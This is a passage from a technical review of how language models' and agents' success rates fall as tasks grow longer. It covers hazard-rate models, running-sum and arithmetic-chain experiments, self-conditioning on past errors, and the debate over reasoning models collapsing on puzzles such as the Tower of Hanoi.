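The chance that two runs at the same task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. The relation also holds for averages over tasks of varying difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. With constant hazard (k = 1), the rate at which two runs both succeed on four-hour tasks equals the ordinary success rate on eight-hour tasks. With a sharp cliff in every task (a very large k), that rate nearly equals the ordinary success rate on four-hour tasks.

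The differences are small, so detecting them takes a lot of data. In one of Zhao's examples, k = 0.8, 1 and 2 all produce the same success curve. At the length where one run succeeds half the time, two runs both succeed 33% of the time for k = 0.8, 36% for k = 1 and 43% for k = 2.

### Averages that flatten the decline

Mixing easy and hard tasks in a test makes the hazard seem to fall, which can badly mislead anyone who extrapolates from the results. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. The last column shows what someone would predict from the four-hour average alone, assuming a single constant hazard.

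| Task length | Half-life of 1 hour | Half-life of 16 hours | Average | Prediction from the 4-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 45% |
| 16 hours | under 0.01% | 50% | 25% | 4% |

At 16 hours the model seems to do six times as well as the single exponential predicts, because the average beyond four hours mostly follows the easier kind of task. That kind already accounts for 93% of the model's successes at four hours, and by 16 hours the model has practically stopped completing the harder kind. On short tasks the single exponential errs in the other direction, predicting 82% when the true average is 73%.

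*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same effect when models try a problem many times. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over many problems shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, because a few very hard problems remain unsolved even after many attempts. One model whose results lacked this tail of very hard problems did not show the power law, which supports the explanation.

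False flatness may explain the falling hazard that Ord reported. When Zhao applied the repeated-run method to METR's data, the main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, the main estimate pointed to a rising hazard, but this held for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The rising estimates could also mean that longer tasks are harder from the start, rather than that agents get worse as they go.

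### What a decisive test needs

Zhao proves that if a model's success on each task falls with length, final results alone, however many are collected, can't rule out that the model handles the early steps equally well in short and long tasks. Finding out whether it does requires examining the steps within each run, on tasks that differ only in length.

The arithmetic chains that Zhao ran at two lengths come close to this. Each step multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from another. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. It did worse on the long version for 65 of the tasks, better for 17 and the same for 18.

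Scoring each step showed where the failures occurred. In a follow-up with lengths of 12, 24, 36 and 48 steps, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Final scores could not have shown that the same six steps had become harder.

A test for a cliff would need more lengths than this, spaced closely around the suspected breaking point. On Mittal's chain, that would mean testing every length from 8 to 16 steps. The test would also need many runs at lengths where the rival explanations predict different success rates. Extra runs at the 50% length can't distinguish constant hazard from k = 2, but a few dozen runs at twice that length probably could, because constant hazard predicts 25% success there and k = 2 predicts 6%.

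The last requirement is to compare several curves by how well they predict results that weren't used to fit them, because a good fit is not enough. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the same results on mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave similar rankings of the models, and their horizons were of the same order of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian instead divided METR's task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Curves that allowed for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes predicted better than the standard straight-line assumption on all twelve accuracy measures, which is stronger evidence for the flat stretch than its appearance on a chart.

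Lengthening a realistic software task without changing anything else about it is much harder than lengthening a chain of arithmetic. Benchmark designers could still record whether each run is correct at a checkpoint fixed in advance, and build longer tasks that begin the same way as shorter ones.

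## What happens when a model carries out a known procedure for many steps?

An agent that fails to repair a program may lack some knowledge, choose a bad plan, or make a mistake while carrying out a good one. Researchers can isolate mistakes of the third kind by writing the whole procedure into the prompt and keeping every step easy. If a model still fails more often as the number of steps grows, the increase can't be due to missing knowledge or a bad plan.

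### A running total over many turns

Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the result. Because the model is given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (their numbers), it can only fail in execution.

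The study ran each model 100 times, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. Both are families of open models. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, which means its reliability averaged at most 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

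Within each family, larger models stayed accurate for more steps, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking, though four sizes are too few to establish a law. The prompt contained everything the models needed, so the larger ones had no advantage from knowing more. A larger network may contain several circuits for the same job, whose errors partly cancel out. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by having a smaller model answer several times per turn and taking the majority answer, which helped only slightly.

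The models had trouble with state tracking, which here meant keeping a correct running total while doing something else. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them, stayed nearly perfect over many turns. When models were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. It fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

### Errors that breed errors

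Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, so a mistake on turn 5 did not count against turn 6. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because the conversation is getting longer, or because it is filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. After a history with no errors, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so length did some harm. But the more errors the history contained, the worse they did, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

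Unlike smaller models, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so wrong sums in the history make another wrong sum more likely.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B had failed in half its runs by turn 15, because each run counted as failed at its first mistake, when the history contained no earlier mistakes to influence the model. The success curve therefore has to be compared with the results for error-free histories. With those histories, the smaller models were more likely to make a mistake at turn 100 than at the start, while the largest model's error rate had hardly changed.

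A single wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then altered one of the model's lines around step 100 so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and did not correct it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

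It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning happens in agents' work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 48% of those in ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general research questions) resembled self-conditioning. They based these judgements on the records alone, and an agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its own history or may have no better idea.

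### What extended reasoning changes

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning, and their accuracy on turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may weaken a model's tendency to match the text that came before. They also deleted the working from earlier turns, and the models' new working did not refer back to their old answers. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect.

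Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. The table shows the results for reasoning models and the error rate per word that each length implies, assuming a constant hazard.

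| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

These are rates after the model has checked and corrected its own working. They come from 20 to 50 runs per model, and all four models date from 2025, well behind the frontier of late 2026. A model can also add up a list of numbers in any order, so the task is not a strict chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices, where order matters, and again found that reasoning greatly increased the number of steps a model could manage.

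Later work suggests that the remedy for self-conditioning is less complete than it seemed. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. On a set of 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% with no prior solution to 41% with one wrong solution and 30% with two. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88% and 86%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99% with one wrong solution and fell to 95% with two. In most tests, telling the models that the solution they were given was wrong did not remove the effect.

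A wrong draft of the same problem misleads a model more than a wrong total from an earlier turn does, which may be why the Qwen3 family appeared immune in the experiment with wrong totals but not in the one with wrong drafts. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in seven open models on multiple-choice science questions, where over 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context.

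Deleting old reasoning, which may have protected the Qwen3 models, can also make a run fail. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from call to call. When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same words into its visible messages did not help, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The model may need its earlier reasoning to appear in the same place as it did during training.

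With the reasoning left in place, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint (62%) got it exactly right, which implies a success rate of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 sessions with the same provider ended without a fingerprint, and some of these were abandoned trial runs. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the overall success rate to 20%.

### Fifteen open models on written-out arithmetic

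*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Each prompt lists between 5 and 95 arithmetic steps, and the model must return the final value. Average accuracy over the 15 models fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points for both Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

If the chance of failure were the same at every step, accuracy of 63% at 5 steps would fall to almost zero at 95. Average accuracy fell far more slowly than that. The average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard arithmetic. Accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Not all the failures were calculation errors, since 43% of the incorrect results at 95 steps contained no answer that the scoring program could read, up from 29% at 5 steps.

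Ten of the models usually showed their steps, which allowed Panda and colleagues to find the first mistake. On average it came after 89% of the steps in the shortest procedures and after 28% in the longest. A constant error rate of 3.9% per step would give 89% and 25%, which is remarkably close. (The agreement may be partly luck. Averaging over unequal models pushes the second figure up, and a rising hazard would push it down.)

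### Nine models and four tasks

Mittal comes down firmly on the side of constant hazard, concluding that "agents rot geometrically". The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models, six of them open and three proprietary. In addition to the hidden chain, which the model explores with tool calls, there are three tasks in which it receives instructions to carry out:

- In *ledger*, it keeps several account balances up to date.
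- In *refchain*, it follows one variable through a series of assignments, among distractions.
- In *cipher*, it applies a series of edits to a short piece of text.

Mittal fitted three curves to each of the 36 combinations of model and task: a geometric curve, a straight line, and a threshold curve that stays high and then drops. The geometric curve scored best in 28 combinations and the threshold curve in the other eight, on a criterion that penalises extra parameters and so favours the geometric curve when data are scarce. The best of the three curves can still fit poorly, as the results for the hidden chain show.

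| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Largest loss in one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 93 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% | 66 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 80 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 53 points |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 53 points |
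| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 67 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 74 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 40 points |

If the chance of failure is the same at every step, success declines geometrically, and doubling a task's length can lower the success rate by at most 25 percentage points. Eight of the nine models lost more than that in one doubling, and the ninth never succeeded. So this task fits geometric decline worst, although Mittal presents it as the sharpest case.

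Mittal does not say how many runs are behind each percentage, but the percentages suggest 15, and the study's total supports that. The other three tasks have 405 combinations of model, task, length and type of context. With 25 runs for each combination and 15 for each of the table's 36 cells, the total would be 10,665, one more than reported. With only 15 runs per cell, either of DeepSeek-V3's large losses could be due to chance, and so could Qwen2.5-7B's odd rise from 7% to 33%. Chance is unlikely to explain the others.

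The text also doesn't match the table. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near the ceiling at two steps, but the table shows seven. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored only 20% at two steps and did better at four, which suggests trouble with the task's format. Across the study, 21% of runs contained a reply that the software could not read as a valid action, and that share rose as the tasks got longer.

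Most of these models date from 2024, and several were small and cheap even then, so all nine are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### An average reliability that predicts nothing

Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses it, with the geometric law, to project success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 steps and 24% at 100. These figures can't follow from that mean, because a system with a per-step reliability of 0.61 would complete 0.61^8, or 2%, of 8-step tasks and would almost never finish 30 steps.

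The projections make sense only as averages over combinations of model and task whose reliability varies widely. Suppose 42% of the combinations had perfect reliability and the rest had a reliability of 0.33. The mean would be 0.61, and average success at 8 steps would be 42%, although each combination would succeed either always or almost never. The projections probably came from projecting each combination separately and averaging the results. An engineer therefore can't use the 42% to predict how a particular agent will do.

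### Shorter histories

Mittal ran the three instruction tasks in three versions to test whether the number of steps or the amount of text lowers reliability. In the *natural* version, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the whole conversation. In the *compressed* version, it also received one instruction per turn, but saw only a recent window of the conversation and a record of the current state. In the *padded* version, it received all the instructions in one prompt.

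Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36% in the natural version, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the padded one. A success rate of 50% would therefore fall to 39%, 33% and 40%, respectively. With a constant chance of failure at each step, it would fall to 25%. All three declines are flatter than that because they pool many models and tasks. The padded version started with a lower success rate but declined at about the same rate as the natural one, so taking turns does not explain why longer tasks were harder. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context, and warns engineers against trimming an agent's history.

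Sinha and colleagues found the opposite. Gemma3-12B kept its running total correct for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. The tasks probably explain the difference. In a running sum, the last total contains everything the model needs, so older turns add only past mistakes for it to imitate. A ledger has several balances, and a model that can no longer see the entries cannot check a doubtful balance.

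Mittal's result therefore shows that cutting useful history does harm, but not that long contexts are harmless. In Zhao's experiments on arithmetic chains, longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the harm. Similarly, in Serval's ledger, the count never failed without irrelevant text, but went wrong in all 20 runs with a block of it before each record.

Cleaning up an agent's history carries a further risk when the agent has changed something outside the conversation, because the error remains there. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just stored a wrong value, edited the record of what they had done, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new agent had to get up to three entries right. Its success rate on them was 66% with a truthful note about the mistake,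 compared with 51% with a neutral note. When the record falsely showed that the correct value was already stored, the success rate was 44%, compared with 50% when the record was unedited. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, correcting the history also corrected the total, because the total existed only in the history.

### Is the hazard constant?

Mittal reports that accuracy per step in long runs averaged 58% over the first third and 44% over the last third, and takes this as evidence that the hazard rises, which would be a departure from the geometric law. But these averages include runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal also reports that such runs rarely recovered. If they never recovered, a constant hazard of 1.3% per step would be enough to produce the same fall over a 32-step run. The steep losses on the hidden chain are better evidence against a constant hazard, though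 they don't show why the longer chains failed.

In clean histories, which exclude runs that have already gone wrong, Sinha and colleagues found a higher hazard at turn 100 for small models and almost no change for the largest. The two studies show that hazard isn't constant in general, but it doesn't always rise either, since it can stay nearly constant when a large enough model does an easy enough task. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a nearly constant hazard. The models in Zhao's experiments had reasoning switched on, and their hazard still rose within single long answers.

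Hazard can also differ between parts of the same step. Besides counting, the model in Serval's ledger had to flag any record it had seen before. Its hazard on flagging rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards, while it never miscounted. Some of the rise came from the task itself, since repeats of records from 300 steps earlier can only occur after step 300. The model missed no more repeats from 5 or 40 steps back late in the run than early on. But it also wrongly flagged new records as repeats 39 times after step 200, compared with once before, as the list of earlier records it could confuse them with grew.

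In other procedures, errors cluster at particular steps. *LEAD* (2026) reports that in a checker-jumping puzzle with a large board, GPT-5.2 got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. In Pai and Xian's tests of gpt-oss-120b on computing MD5, seven of the long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47 of 64, while none of the successful runs did.

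## Do reasoning models collapse on puzzles of growing size?

Most of the experiments so far gave the model the procedure in the prompt. With a puzzle, the model usually has to work out the moves itself, and a researcher can make the solution longer without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four such puzzles and reported that accuracy collapsed to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. The study drew wide press coverage and a series of replies.

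| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping forwards | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | About 4 pieces of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
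| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. For Claude and DeepSeek, the researchers also tested versions that don't reason at length. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. They checked every move with a simulator and failed any answer that contained an illegal move.

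On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on the largest ones both kinds failed. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point they wrote less, although most were far below their output limits. Their output fell most in o3-mini and less in Claude.

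Adding a solution method to the prompt made little difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. For the Tower of Hanoi, the method was a short recursive program that determines every move, so the model only had to carry it out. For Checker Jumping, it was a backtracking search, which tries legal moves and undoes those that lead nowhere, so the model still had to find the solution. Only the Tower of Hanoi result therefore shows a failure to execute a known procedure.

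### What constant hazard predicts for the Tower of Hanoi

All the smaller disks have to move out of the way before the largest disk can move, and then move back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle if its per-step reliability never changed.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
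|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | under 0.01% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 77% with 8 disks to 2% with 12. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the error rate per move is constant. Progress is also hard to see on such a chart. A model with one-tenth of the errors can manage only about three more disks, because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves and three more disks therefore require about eight times as many.

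Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell faster than it would have if the chance of error were the same on every move (a constant hazard). With extended thinking, it solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time and the 8-disk puzzle almost never. Even if "almost every time" meant only 90%, a constant hazard would result in a 42% success rate at 8 disks.

DeepSeek-R1's last drop, by contrast, is no steeper than expected. It solved 18% of 8-disk puzzles and no 9-disk puzzles. At a constant hazard, it would be expected to solve about 3% of 9-disk puzzles, or less than one in 25 attempts.

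The River Crossing result is harder to judge. The prompt included a complete solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format, so the models could solve that size by copying. They failed at the next size, three pairs, typically by the fourth of the 11 moves.

Claude made its first error at different points in the same sequence of moves, which suggests that failure doesn't simply set in after a certain number of moves. The shortest solutions to the puzzles with 8, 10 and 12 disks all begin with the same 255 moves, because the eight smallest disks must first move to the third peg. Yet Claude typically made its first error around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks. It got past move 100 with 10 disks, but failed before move 50 with 12. The difference could be due to the size of the puzzle or to chance.

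To check whether random choice of tokens caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. It still failed at 8 disks, so random choice isn't needed for failure. But this test can't show that the decline is abrupt, because the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, and a model that always gives the same answer must score either 0% or 100% at each size.

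### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen, who credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised three main objections.

One explanation was that the models reached their 64,000-token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a list for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. But the models collapsed at around 8 disks, where the list needs only about 2,600. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit but argues that models choose to stop early, citing a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

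Stopping early may explain some failures, especially on very large puzzles. But at 8 disks, the Apple simulator usually detected an illegal move around move 40 or 50 of 255, which stopping early doesn't explain. Shojaee and colleagues nevertheless removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised study.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. When the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study had counted the models' answers at those sizes as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes too. They pointed out that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable, so the error had made the range of failure look wider but had not caused the collapse.

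Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than to write out all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data and that running one would bypass the ability they wanted to test.

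Both positions are reasonable because they concern different abilities. A model that writes a correct program knows the method, so its failure to list the moves doesn't show that it misunderstands the puzzle. But it may still make a mistake when carrying out the method hundreds of times, and that ability matters when no program can do the work. Someone who only needs the puzzle solved is better off asking for the program.

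### Fewer moves at a time

If the length of the answer caused the collapse, asking for a few moves at a time should prevent it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of 3 to 10 disks, ten times at each size. Each request started from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles of about 8 disks or more.

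This is good evidence against the output limit as the main cause. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the decline, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right, and a steady error rate would compound as before.

The same researchers repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves, and had little trouble with small puzzles where the boat holds two. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three. That puzzle is far shorter than the one with 100 pairs, but few sequences of crossings solve it, and a single wrong choice can spoil the plan. A larger boat allows a simple routine that the model can repeat. Difficulty in this puzzle therefore depends more on how tightly the rules constrain each choice than on the number of moves.

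*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) turned the Tower of Hanoi into a task for agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk per tool call. The software blocked illegal moves, reported the new position after each legal one, and kept the full history in the prompt. The agents no longer had to track the state themselves, yet they collapsed on smaller puzzles than the same models did when writing out the whole solution at once.

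The agents usually failed by getting stuck in loops. With 8 disks, when an agent returned to a position it had seen before, it repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. As the puzzles grew, the agents' choices became less like the best moves but also less like random ones, which suggests fixed habits more than guessing. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the agents failed are uncertain.

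The two-state model of errors and repairs describes this kind of failure better than the compounding formula, which doesn't apply because no legal move in the Tower of Hanoi makes the puzzle unsolvable. Even an agent that moved at random would eventually finish, though it might take an enormous number of moves. But an agent in a loop has almost no chance of getting back on track, even though the solution is still reachable.

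Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw similar loops when they had two copies of Gemini take turns. The pair began to struggle at 4 disks, mostly making legal moves back and forth. The pair kept using many tokens on puzzles it couldn't solve, whereas the single model used fewer per request once the puzzles became too hard. Models can therefore fail without reasoning less, so the drop in tokens that Shojaee and colleagues found can't be the general cause of collapse.

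### The same puzzle with more moves

Adding disks changes the puzzle as well as the number of moves. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) separated these effects in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* by keeping the puzzle at 10 disks and varying c, the number of initial moves they asked for. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, usually with 200 samples at each value of c.

The prompt gave an explicit rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and counts digits from the right until it reaches a 1, and that count gives the disk, starting from the smallest. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers also shuffled the disks' labels so that the model couldn't recite a memorised solution.

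Accuracy still collapsed. Across the tasks in the study, a constant error rate per token fitted the results badly, because accuracy stayed close to 100% on short tasks and then fell quickly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors inside the model add up until they cross a threshold. In their formula, success is the chance that the sum of q squared random errors stays below the threshold, where the typical size of each error grows in proportion to the task length c. If q is 2, this simplifies to

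S(c) = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c^2))

where r sets the level of noise. The table compares this curve with constant hazard, giving each length as a multiple of the length at which success is 50%.

| Length | Constant hazard | Threshold formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% |

On the threshold curve, success falls by 44 points when the length doubles from 0.5 to 1, well over the 25-point maximum under constant hazard. At longer lengths the fall slows, and the two curves end up close together, so a researcher who tested only long tasks could easily miss the steep drop.

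This is the best evidence here that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can drop sharply even when the puzzle doesn't get larger. It supports the shape of the curve more strongly than the explanation for it, because a version of the formula in which errors grow with the square root of the length fitted about as well, though its values of q are harder to interpret.

The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the number of digits. When the prompt prescribed one method of adding, the results fit the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, accuracy can drop suddenly at a certain length simply because the model changes its method there.

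### Graphs of controlled depth

The solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle appears in many textbooks. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead tested models on newly generated graphs, which are networks of numbered points joined by one-way links. The model had to find a path from one point to another.

The researchers controlled difficulty with two numbers. The *lookahead* is how many rounds of search a solver needs before it can tell which first step is right, and the *number of branches* is how many first steps are available. They used lookaheads from 2 to 800 and from 2 to 16 branches, with ten graphs for each combination.

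On the hard category of an older test, where the average lookahead was below 2, o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%. On the new graphs, the models' accuracy dropped abruptly at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when the graphs had more branches. The researchers tested OpenAI's larger o3 model only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found 10% of the paths in graphs with two branches and none in graphs with more.

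The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, so the limits can't explain the drop. But longer lookaheads also make the prompt longer, because the graph needs more links. A simpler version of the task, in which the graph was a single chain with no branches, shows that neither the number of steps nor the amount of text is enough to cause failure. Accuracy still fell on long chains when the prompt listed the links in random order. When it listed the same links in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect, because they no longer had to search the list for each next link.

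The researchers read 20 of R1's attempts that wrongly concluded there was no path. In 15, R1 overlooked a link that it needed and had already mentioned, and in five it missed one of the links from the starting point. After the mistake, R1 usually reasoned correctly but along the wrong branch, so a single mistake was enough to make the answer wrong.

The models failed sooner when the researchers turned the graphs into logic problems in ordinary language, with facts such as "everyone who is A is B". The model only had to give the next step of a proof. R1's and o3's accuracy began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64, and settled near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, which is what guessing would produce. The baseline for a task like this is the guessing rate, not zero, so accuracy that levels off above zero can mean that the model has stopped solving the problem at all.

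Most real problems are easier than the hardest graphs. In a large graph of Wikidata facts, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. The margin is smaller for mathematical proofs. In a collection of real ones, the median length was 16 steps and a quarter had more than 32, and the models' ability to find a planted error also dropped sharply in longer proofs. (The length of a proof is only a rough counterpart of lookahead, and the data were noisy.)

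### An earlier version of the dispute

Researchers had argued about similar failures before reasoning models existed. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. The share of fully correct answers fell as the problems required more steps in sequence. *Faith and Fate* suggested that the transformer, the type of network behind these models, has trouble combining many simple operations. It also found that an early mistake often led to a wrong answer even when the later calculations were correct, much as R1's early mistakes did on the graphs.

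Models that write out their working can compute more than models that answer immediately, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Raju and Netrapalli tested reasoning models on the same two kinds of task and found that accuracy followed their threshold curve.

Multiplication also improved when the prompt told the model to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that every digit carried a label for its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. If the model had simply been unable to combine the operations, labelling the digits should not have helped so much.

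### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Each puzzle had explicit rules, a program that checked the answer, and five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both did far better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the Apple study.

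No model was best on every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past level 3. GPT-5 Pro got furthest on Checker Jumping, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. Averaged over all puzzles and models, the pass rate fell most between levels 3 and 4.

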